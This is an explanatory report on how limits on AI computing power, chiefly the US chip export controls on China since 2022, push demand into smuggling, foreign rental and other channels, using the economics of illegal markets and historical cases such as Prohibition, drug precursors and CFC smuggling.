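# Black Markets and Hijacked Machines: How Limits on AI Computing Power Can Push Demand Out of Sight

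## What compute controls restrict, and where blocked demand can go

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), measured in operations or in numbers of chips. A compute control is any rule that limits who may buy, hold, rent or use large amounts of it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips buyers in China can get. More recently, the European Union and California have attached legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations.

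A company that loses access to chips still wants them. Some Chinese buyers have turned to smugglers, and others rent machines in data centres abroad. Criminals also steal computing power, but they did so before any government restricted AI chips, so hidden computing is not by itself evidence that the controls caused it.

### What an AI chip does

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of these calculations at once, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centres. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, while Google and Amazon design their own. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*,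 an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

The finished model runs on the same sort of chip used to train it. Each answer takes a new round of arithmetic with the model's weights, called inference. One answer needs far less compute than a training run, but popular services produce billions of them, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference accounts for most of the world's AI compute. Running one copy of a large model is much easier to hide than training a leading one, because by their estimate it may need only a few dozen chips rather than tens of thousands.

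### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation uses numbers that are eight binary digits long; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

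American regulators use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which also takes account of bit length. Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip performs each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that one repeats the calculation for every bit length the chip supports and keeps the highest result.

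The H100 makes a convenient example. *peak FLOPS*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, lists the parts needed for the sum. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the circuits that do matrix arithmetic, and each completes 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per tick of the clock. The clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Multiplying the three gives about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, and so

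TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

At 8 bits the chip works about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP hardly changes. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for data in which the chip can skip certain zeros, but TPP is based only on the speed of "dense" arithmetic, with nothing skipped.

Both measures come from specifications on paper. Memory and the links between chips also affect how fast a real system runs, and those links mattered a good deal in the history of the American rules.

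### Why compute looks governable

The case for controlling AI through its hardware rests largely on four properties that Sastry and colleagues set out. Several of their paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company with an obvious interest in the subject. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious of this connection in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work.

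Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a building that uses that much power needs permits and a large grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut other people off from it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Published algorithms lack this property, as the US government found when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its supply is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

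These properties are strongest at the factory and in large data centres, and weaker in between. Chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and chips stored in a warehouse draw no power. Even a data centre can be hard to assess from outside. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there. They also expect governability to decline slowly, because better algorithms need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. But they argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving performance.

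The same paper predicts that people will try to evade compute controls, especially those that cut off access to chips. In early 2024, it already cited smuggling, the use of uncontrolled chips and cloud rental as responses to the American rules. It warns that "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts." In the longer term, it expects shut-out buyers to use larger numbers of weaker chips and to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would leave the United States with less to control.

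### Three kinds of control

An export control requires a government licence before a good or technology goes to certain countries, users or uses. The American chip rules for China are the main case. They stop the buyer from legally getting the chip itself, so a buyer who wants one badly enough has a reason to break the law.

The EU and California regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. An American executive order of October 2023 also required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President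 Trump revoked it in January 2025. Performing that many operations would take 50,000 H100s about 78 days at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

Size thresholds give developers less reason to evade, since a company that meets the duties may go ahead and train. Developers can still be tempted to stay just under the threshold or misstate their total compute. Sastry and colleagues note that they could also look for algorithms that need fewer operations, though developers have strong reasons to do that anyway.

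No government has adopted a cap on all large AI training, though Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty for a global compute cap in 2023. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a milder measure, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and compute providers would check the notification before granting access. People would probably evade a cap differently from an export control, because a cap would forbid a use of chips that their owner had bought lawfully. An owner could use a cluster to answer customers' questions one month and break the cap the next by training a large model on it.

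Only the export controls have been in force long enough to produce much evidence on evasion. The EU's duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so researchers must still mostly infer what happens under thresholds and caps from the Chinese case and from other controlled goods.

### The American chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It blocked sales to China and Macau of chips that both had fast links to other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a performance measure nearly the same as today's TPP. Nvidia then legally designed chips for China with slower links, but BIS concluded that these offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

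On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test. According to CSET, a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and it had at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. The lower threshold addressed the worry that Chinese firms would simply buy more of the weaker chips, and the density test exempted older ones. The H100's TPP of 15,830 was more than three times the higher threshold. BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries, partly to prevent diversion, in which a controlled good is sold to a permitted buyer and then sent to a forbidden one. The rule also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but they could still rent chips from a cloud provider, a gap that CSET pointed out at the time.

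In response, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. Three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the sales stopped. In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to the H20, then partly relaxed it later that year.

Policy towards the rest of the world also changed. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

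The largest loosening came on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for China licence applications with case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls within these limits. The TPP limit is also well above the TPP of the H100, which CSET used in 2023 as its example of a likely refusal. The written conditions are strict: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume the seller has shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users.

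Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries under this rule as negligible, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising them. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China and then stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

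Two days after that announcement, on 19 November 2026, BIS tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists three main changes for chip buyers: a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule. As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can in principle obtain a licensed H200, but Nvidia is not shipping any, and more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

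These reversals make it harder to blame hidden trade on "the controls". The set of banned chips has changed repeatedly in four years, and for part of 2026 Chinese buyers were short of chips that the US government was willing to license.

### Where blocked demand can go

Displacement occurs when a restriction moves demand from the restricted channel to another one. Leakage is a narrower term for the part of the restricted demand that buyers still meet with controlled goods through forbidden channels. A Chinese laboratory that switches to Chinese chips is an example of displacement but not leakage. Blocked demand has seven plausible destinations.

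- Smuggled chips. Intermediaries divert controlled chips to forbidden buyers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that such chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.
- Rental abroad. Through remote access, a customer uses chips over the internet in a data centre that someone else owns, often in another country. No chip has to cross the Chinese border, and for most of the period since 2022 the practice was largely lawful.
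- Hijacked compute, meaning computing power that someone uses without the consent of whoever pays for it. The thief may work through stolen cloud accounts or through a botnet, a network of infected machines under one operator's direction. Sastry and colleagues considered this a limited threat to excludability, since an owner who notices an intruder can easily throw them out.
- Pooled scattered hardware. Low-communication training lets separate machines train one model while they exchange data rarely and in compressed form, which might allow many small sites to stand in for one large and visible one.
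- Domestic chips. Huawei's Ascend series accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. The company's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.
- More efficient methods. Researchers who cannot get more chips can look for algorithms that do more with the ones they have.
- Going without. The buyer trains a smaller model, or trains it later, or gives up. This is the result that an export control aims for, and it leaves no trace in court files or customs data. The best evidence of it tends to come from complaints, such as the remark by the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which IFP quotes, that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and that money never had been.

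## Why a restriction can create an illegal market: price, risk and profit

When a rule stops most legal sales of AI chips to a country, buyers there compete for fewer chips and the price rises. A Chinese company with plenty of money, for example, can offer more than the usual price for a chip it cannot legally buy. Anyone who buys the chip at the ordinary price in a permitted country and resells it in the restricted one earns the difference. More people enter this trade as long as the resale price covers the cost of the chip and the risk of getting caught. The chips they bring in lower the price until the last smuggler to enter only breaks even.

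### The break-even price

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out this price for a competitive market. They wrote about drugs, but their model also covers other banned goods. Let c be the cost of the good, p the chance that the authorities catch the smuggler and confiscate it, and F the further penalty, expressed in money. The smuggler gets to sell the good with probability 1 − p, so the expected revenue is (1 − p)P. The expected cost is c + pF, since the smuggler pays for the good either way but pays the penalty only if caught. Setting the two equal gives

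P = (c + pF)/(1 − p)

If c = 100, p = 0.1 and F = 50, the price is 105/0.9, or about 117. Roughly 11 of the extra 17 cover confiscated goods, and the other 6 cover penalties.

| Chance of getting caught (p) | Further penalty (F) | Break-even price (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 117 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 250 |

Tripling the chance of getting caught raises the price about as much as making the penalty ten times larger, because a smuggler who is caught also loses goods worth 100. The full formula adds the cost of avoiding capture to c. For chips, that cost would include setting up shell companies and trading without courts to enforce contracts. If it were 20 in the first example, the price would be about 139.

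In this model smugglers earn no excess profit on average. Those who avoid getting caught do, and their profit rises with penalties, from 17 per unit in the first row of the table to 67 in the second. Large profits in individual cases are therefore compatible with a risky and competitive trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double the annual BIS budget for enforcing export controls.

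The formula assumes that a smuggler who is caught also loses the goods, which is often wrong for chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of diverted compute has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. According to the paper, detection is easier than interception because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. By then the chips are in China and the smuggler has been paid. If the authorities seize only 2 per cent of shipments but later impose a penalty of 50 on a quarter of all shipments, the break-even price is (100 + 0.25 × 50)/0.98, or about 115, almost the same as in the first example.

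Early estimates of the added cost of smuggling were low. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, considered two methods. Smugglers who placed many small orders through shell companies would get about 20 per cent less computing performance per dollar than ordinary buyers, which is equivalent to paying 25 per cent more for the same performance. With bulk orders through a real cloud company acting as a front, the loss would be only 3 per cent. Both figures were very uncertain, and the range for shell companies was 0.4 to 96 per cent. Grunewald and Aird also assumed that smugglers would charge only enough to break even, but noted that they might be able to charge far more.

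It seems they could. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. In one case it lists, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Either the risks were greater than Grunewald and Aird expected, or too few people had the contacts and capital to enter the trade and drive the price down. The formula is best read as an estimate of the minimum price.

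### What tougher enforcement does to total spending

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Demand is inelastic if this number is below one.

If tougher enforcement raises the price by 50 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, the quantity sold falls by about 18 per cent (1.5^(−0.5) ≈ 0.816), and total spending rises by about 22 per cent (1.5 × 0.816 ≈ 1.22). With an elasticity of 1.5, the same price rise cuts the quantity by about 46 per cent, and spending falls by about 18 per cent.

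Becker and colleagues' main result is that when demand is inelastic, enforcement reduces sales of an illegal good but increases the money spent on it. In a competitive market, suppliers' costs equal their revenue, so more people and resources go into smuggling even as fewer goods get through. They put the elasticity of demand for drugs at around one-half, though they considered none of the estimates reliable.

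They also concluded that, at this elasticity, a war on drugs makes sense only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to the users. That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to export controls, because their calculation counts the higher cost of supplying drugs as a loss to society, while the US government has little reason to mind if Chinese companies pay more for chips. But the prediction about spending still applies, so a successful crackdown on chip smuggling could leave the remaining smugglers with more revenue than before.

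Demand for smuggled chips should be more sensitive to price than demand for compute in general, because buyers have alternatives. Reuters reported that some companies looked into renting instead when prices for Nvidia's B300 servers nearly doubled in early 2026 (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). Semafor reported that some of China's biggest technology firms were scrambling to buy Huawei chips.

But these alternatives had limits. CNAS looked at 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known, and only two had used Chinese chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware, June 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, described the output of Huawei's newest chip as limited and its software as well behind Nvidia's. By then, Chinese companies were modifying gaming GPUs to run AI models, which suggests they lacked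 good substitutes.

Demand is therefore probably inelastic in the short run and will become more elastic if Huawei can expand production. The American rule of November 2026 makes demand less elastic, because restricting rental abroad takes away one alternative and makes buyers more dependent on the rest. A proper estimate of the elasticity would need quantities as well as prices, and the quantities of smuggled chips are known only roughly.

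### How chips differ from drugs

Unlike a drug, which is consumed once, an AI chip can work for years. Enforcement therefore cuts the flow of new chips into China but does not remove those already there. Their owners can keep using them, rent them out or resell them, so a crackdown takes time to have its full effect.

Chips also go out of date quickly, which affects the incentive to smuggle. Grunewald and Aird pointed out that a fixed performance threshold lets the gap between the best legal chip and the best chip in the world widen every year. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but a shortage can push their prices up. Servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost about 200,000 yuan in China in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

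A smuggled server also needs electricity, fast networking and repairs. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems and told Reuters that, as systems grow larger and more complex, "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure". The company has an interest in saying so, and its refusal has not stopped people from using the chips. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from broken banned GPUs. The lack of official support probably matters most in a large cluster, where thousands of chips must work together and a few faults can delay the rest.

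Another difference is that nobody can make these chips in a hidden workshop. Almost every smuggled Nvidia chip was once part of an ordinary sale by Nvidia or a server maker, so smugglers compete with legal buyers for the same supply. Investigators can therefore start from the seller's records.

Exporting the chips to China without a licence breaks American law, but reselling them inside China is legal. Economists would call the Chinese end of the trade a grey market, meaning trade outside authorised channels that is legal where the sale takes place. Sellers there have little need to hide, and CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Buyers do run some risk. Sources told Pan and colleagues that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions.

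### Prices in China since the first controls

If the theory is right, prices in China should rise above those elsewhere when legal supply shrinks or smuggling becomes riskier, and fall back when legal supply recovers or smuggling becomes safer. The evidence comes mostly from journalists who spoke to traders, and some of the figures are asking prices rather than prices from completed sales.

After the first American controls, vendors in Shenzhen's electronics markets offered A100 chips for $20,000 each, about double the usual price, according to a Reuters investigation that TechPowerUp quoted. By September 2024, however, four small Chinese cloud providers were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with around $10 an hour for a similar server in the United States, according to Financial Times findings reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to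 rent in China*.

Surprisingly, a banned product can be cheaper to rent in the country that cannot legally buy it. The Financial Times took the low rents as a sign of widespread smuggling and a strong resale market. The durability of chips may also help explain the low rents, because an owner who has already paid for a server gains by renting it out at any price above the cost of electricity and staff. A temporary surplus can therefore push rents far below the level that would justify buying a new server.

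However, the comparison covered only small providers and one older chip. A start-up could get eight A100s cheaply in 2024, but a leading laboratory may not have been able to get thousands of new chips linked together.

Events in 2025 fit the theory well. In April the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and demand for the smuggled B200, a much stronger chip, rose sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025), again citing the Financial Times, reports that by July a server with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan in China, about 50 per cent more than in the United States. The market then quietened when Nvidia announced that Washington would soon license the H20. Even an inferior legal chip evidently took some business away from smugglers.

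The largest increases came in 2026, for servers with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. The last price in the table below comes from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | about $500,000 | about 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
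| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | about $550,000 | about 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | nearly $400,000 | nearly 3 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | not given | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

The American price for June is lower than the April price, probably because the two reports gave prices for different versions of the server. Using the April price would give a ratio of about 2. The November price is the top of a range, so the actual increase may be smaller.

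Traders mainly attributed the higher chip prices to enforcement. Prices rose sharply after March, when American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged smuggling scheme. Taiwan and Malaysia also tightened their checks, and one trader told the Financial Times that the business was becoming riskier for intermediaries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*.

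Enforcement was only one cause of the rise in the Chinese price. Three Chinese AI developers reported that usage of their models in February and March was as much as six or seven times higher than in December, so demand for chips was growing fast. Chinese customs added to the shortage by blocking the H200 after Washington had approved its export. Memory chips also became more expensive worldwide, but that would have raised the American price too. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the American price rose by about 10 per cent and the Chinese price by about 75 per cent. American enforcement, the Chinese customs block and the growth in Chinese demand account for the difference, in unknown proportions.

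The break-even formula also suggests that smugglers were no longer selling near cost. If they risked only losing the goods, a price of 1.9 times the American one would cover a 47 per cent chance of confiscation, and a price of five times would cover an 80 per cent chance. The authorities were surely not stopping four shipments out of five. Some smugglers may have charged a lot extra for the risk of prison, but more likely the few people who could still supply B300s charged whatever buyers would pay.

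Rents rose too. By June 2026, a Financial Times survey found that renting GPUs in China cost at least as much as in the United States, so the 2024 discount had disappeared. Pan and colleagues reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server. At that rate, a buyer who had paid 7 million yuan would need about 37 months to earn it back, not counting power and staff. That is a long time for hardware that ages so quickly, which suggests buyers expected the shortage to last or badly needed the chips at once.

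The remote-access rule of November 2026 pushed prices down outside China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and that rental prices in Asia dipped. Lower prices abroad and high prices in China make it more profitable to smuggle servers into the country. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would limit the number available to smugglers there.

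### The net effect of a control

Prices show how scarce chips are, but not how much compute a control has kept from its target. The net effect of a control is the legal supply it removes, minus leakage, minus the substitutes that buyers turn to because of it:

net effect = legal supply removed − leakage − extra substitutes

Suppose that a country's companies would have bought 100 chips without a control but can legally buy only 20 with it, so the control removes 80 legal purchases. If smugglers bring in 30 chips and companies replace another 25 with domestic and rented ones, the net loss is 25 chips. The replacements include only the additional domestic and rented chips that companies use because of the control, since they would have used some anyway.

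The hardest number to estimate is how much buyers would have bought without the control, because nobody can observe it. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. This implies totals of roughly 2 million for China and 22 million for the world. If China would otherwise have had a fifth of the world's compute, or 4.4 million H100-equivalents, the controls left it 2.4 million short. If it would have had only a tenth, the shortfall was 0.2 million. The controls therefore achieved twelve times as much in the first case, with a black market of the same size. These totals exclude compute that Chinese companies rented abroad, which would reduce the shortfall in either case.

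The calculation should also leave out chips that American rules allowed but China refused. These include the H20, which Beijing restricted after Washington lifted its own restrictions in 2025, and the H200s that Chinese customs turned away in early 2026. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that small legal shipments had resumed by September 2026. The amount of legal supply that the controls removed therefore also changed from month to month.

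A large black market is weak evidence that a control has failed. If demand is inelastic, a working control can increase the market's value, because buyers spend more in total on fewer chips. A fixed budget also buys less at the higher price. At April 2026 prices, the money needed for 100 B300 servers in the United States bought only about 54 in China. A small black market isn't good evidence of success either. If Chinese companies could cheaply rent all the compute they wanted abroad, smugglers would lose most of their customers, but the control would achieve very little.

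## What happened with alcohol, drug ingredients, refrigerants, nuclear parts and chips for Russia

The American controls on AI chips are four years old, but governments have restricted other goods for much longer. In the five cases below, researchers or inspectors tried to work out how much still got through, how long the restriction had an effect, and where buyers went instead. The evidence is weakest for the most famous case, American Prohibition.

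### Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, though not drinking itself. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists have inferred consumption from its consequences. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) used deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. It estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Consumption hardly changed when the ban ended, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

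A one-third drop in drinking after more than ten years of bootlegging would be a large effect. But drinking didn't jump when alcohol became legal again, as one would expect if the ban had been holding it down by that much. The Depression, taxes or a change in habits may have caused part of the drop.

The proxies also have problems. Arrests depend on how hard the police are looking. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, so a rise in drinking shows up late in the death rate, while a fall can show up quickly because the liver recovers. Cirrhosis deaths had also begun to fall before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used state-level data and found that state bans, many of which began before the national one, had little effect on cirrhosis.

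In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), Miron controlled for other influences on drinking and concluded that Prohibition had "a modest and possibly even a positive effect" on consumption. Drinkers may not have responded much to price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Miron found some support for a third explanation, that prices didn't rise much because bootleggers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply.

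That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with price quotations that the economist Irving Fisher collected at the time. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of prohibition, the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent in these quotations, brandy by 433 per cent and spirits by 270 per cent. Fisher supported Prohibition and used the figures to argue that it was working. No systematic price data exist to settle the question.

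Prohibition changed what people drank as well as how much. Bootleggers preferred whiskey to beer because beer is bulky and most of the cost of selling an illegal product comes from avoiding detection. By Fisher's figures, the price of beer relative to spirits more than doubled, and people drank more spirits than before the ban.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

In the 1990s, illegal producers made most American methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which were also ingredients in cold medicines. In mid-1995, the US government closed two suppliers that had been selling large amounts of these chemicals to the illegal trade. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used price, hospital and arrest records to measure what happened next, mainly in California.

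The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine did not change, so a wider event is less likely to have caused the drop in amphetamine admissions.

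The price was back to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months.

Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had earlier questioned similar findings about the mid-1990s controls. National price data showed no increase in 1995, though a national quarterly average could easily hide a short rise in one state. A survey-based estimate of the number of new users showed no fall. But national emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31 per cent while those for other drugs rose by 6 per cent, and the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996.

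Reuter and Caulkins also argued that evaluators should measure a control's cumulative effect rather than its peak. If admissions halve and then recover evenly over 18 months, the control has prevented the equivalent of four and a half months of normal admissions. A control that cut admissions by a steady 10 per cent would prevent as many in 45 months, despite its smaller peak effect.

Governments have tried many controls of this kind, and the table gives six examples. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against drug ingredients and judged 14 of the measures effective.

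| Measure | Drug | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 US wholesale controls | Heroin | Price up 93% | 2–5 years |
| 1989 US wholesale controls | Cocaine | Price up 36% | 1–2 years |
| 1995 US supplier closure | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions down 50% | About 18 months |
| 2004–06 US state pharmacy laws | Methamphetamine | Laboratories down 36% | No fall in drug use |
| 2006 US sodium permanganate rule | Cocaine | Price up 100%, use in past year down 32% | At least 7 years |
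| 2007 Mexican supplier closure | Methamphetamine | US use in past month down 45% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Some of these figures probably overstate what the controls did. The 1989 law took effect in the same year that the American and Colombian governments attacked the cocaine trade. Reuter and Caulkins noted that emergency visits for drugs other than methamphetamine also fell by about a quarter. Giommoni and colleagues rated seven of the studies at high risk of having been influenced by outside events.

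Cocaine producers need an oxidising agent, and the 1989 law restricted the usual one, potassium permanganate. American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, surged in the early 2000s. The 2006 rule restricted that too, and several indicators had barely recovered when the studies ended five to eight years later. The reviewers think the effects on methamphetamine were shorter because its producers have more recipes to choose from and can move their laboratories more easily. They say those effects usually lasted four months to two years, though the effects of the 2007 Mexican closure lasted much longer.

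The pharmacy laws limited sales of cold medicine to the public. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no change in consumption. Most of the closed laboratories were small, and large producers didn't buy their ingredients in pharmacies.

Freylejer and Orr, whose research Giommoni and colleagues summarise, found that the laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine inside the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Dealers then imported more of the finished drug from Mexico, whose market share rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent near the border. This switch prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase the laws would otherwise have caused. Czech producers responded to a similar law by getting their ingredients from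 neighbouring countries with looser rules.

### Refrigerants and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries stopped producing and importing them by 1996, apart from small exemptions. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs, which developing countries could legally produce and import until 2010.

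The Minnesota Daily reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. Officials estimated that 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, had entered the country illegally in a single year, while all their seizures to date came to 1.5 million pounds. The risk of confiscation was therefore below 8 per cent, and by the break-even formula a mark-up of less than a tenth would have covered it. Most of the price gap was profit, and the United States widened the gap by taxing legal CFCs heavily. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* put the smuggled share of the shrinking American market at up to 30 per cent.

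For Europe, analysts could measure the trade more directly. The Dehon Group, which had about a third of Europe's CFC business, estimated total sales from its own market share. According to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*, subtracting the legal supply from permitted production, stockpiles and recycling left about 8,000 tonnes of smuggled CFCs in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996. The method is sensible, but small errors matter because the result is the difference between two large numbers. If sales were 30,000 tonnes and legal supply 22,000, a 5 per cent error in sales would change the smuggling estimate by nearly 19 per cent.

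Estimates of the global illegal trade in the mid-1990s differ by almost a factor of two. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigated the trade undercover, put it at 20,000 tonnes a year in *Unfinished Business*. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from a refrigerant industry website, puts it at up to 38,000 tonnes, or 20 per cent of legal trade.

Total use nevertheless collapsed. Gaia Discovery, an environmental news site, puts world consumption, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, at 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 and about 34,800 in 2006. The industry history cites a UN estimate that smugglers were still bringing up to 14,000 tonnes a year into developing countries in 2006. That is up to 40 per cent of the legal figure, a high share mainly because legal consumption had fallen so far. Even if all of it came on top of recorded consumption, the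 total would be about 48,800 tonnes, more than 95 per cent below the 1986 level.

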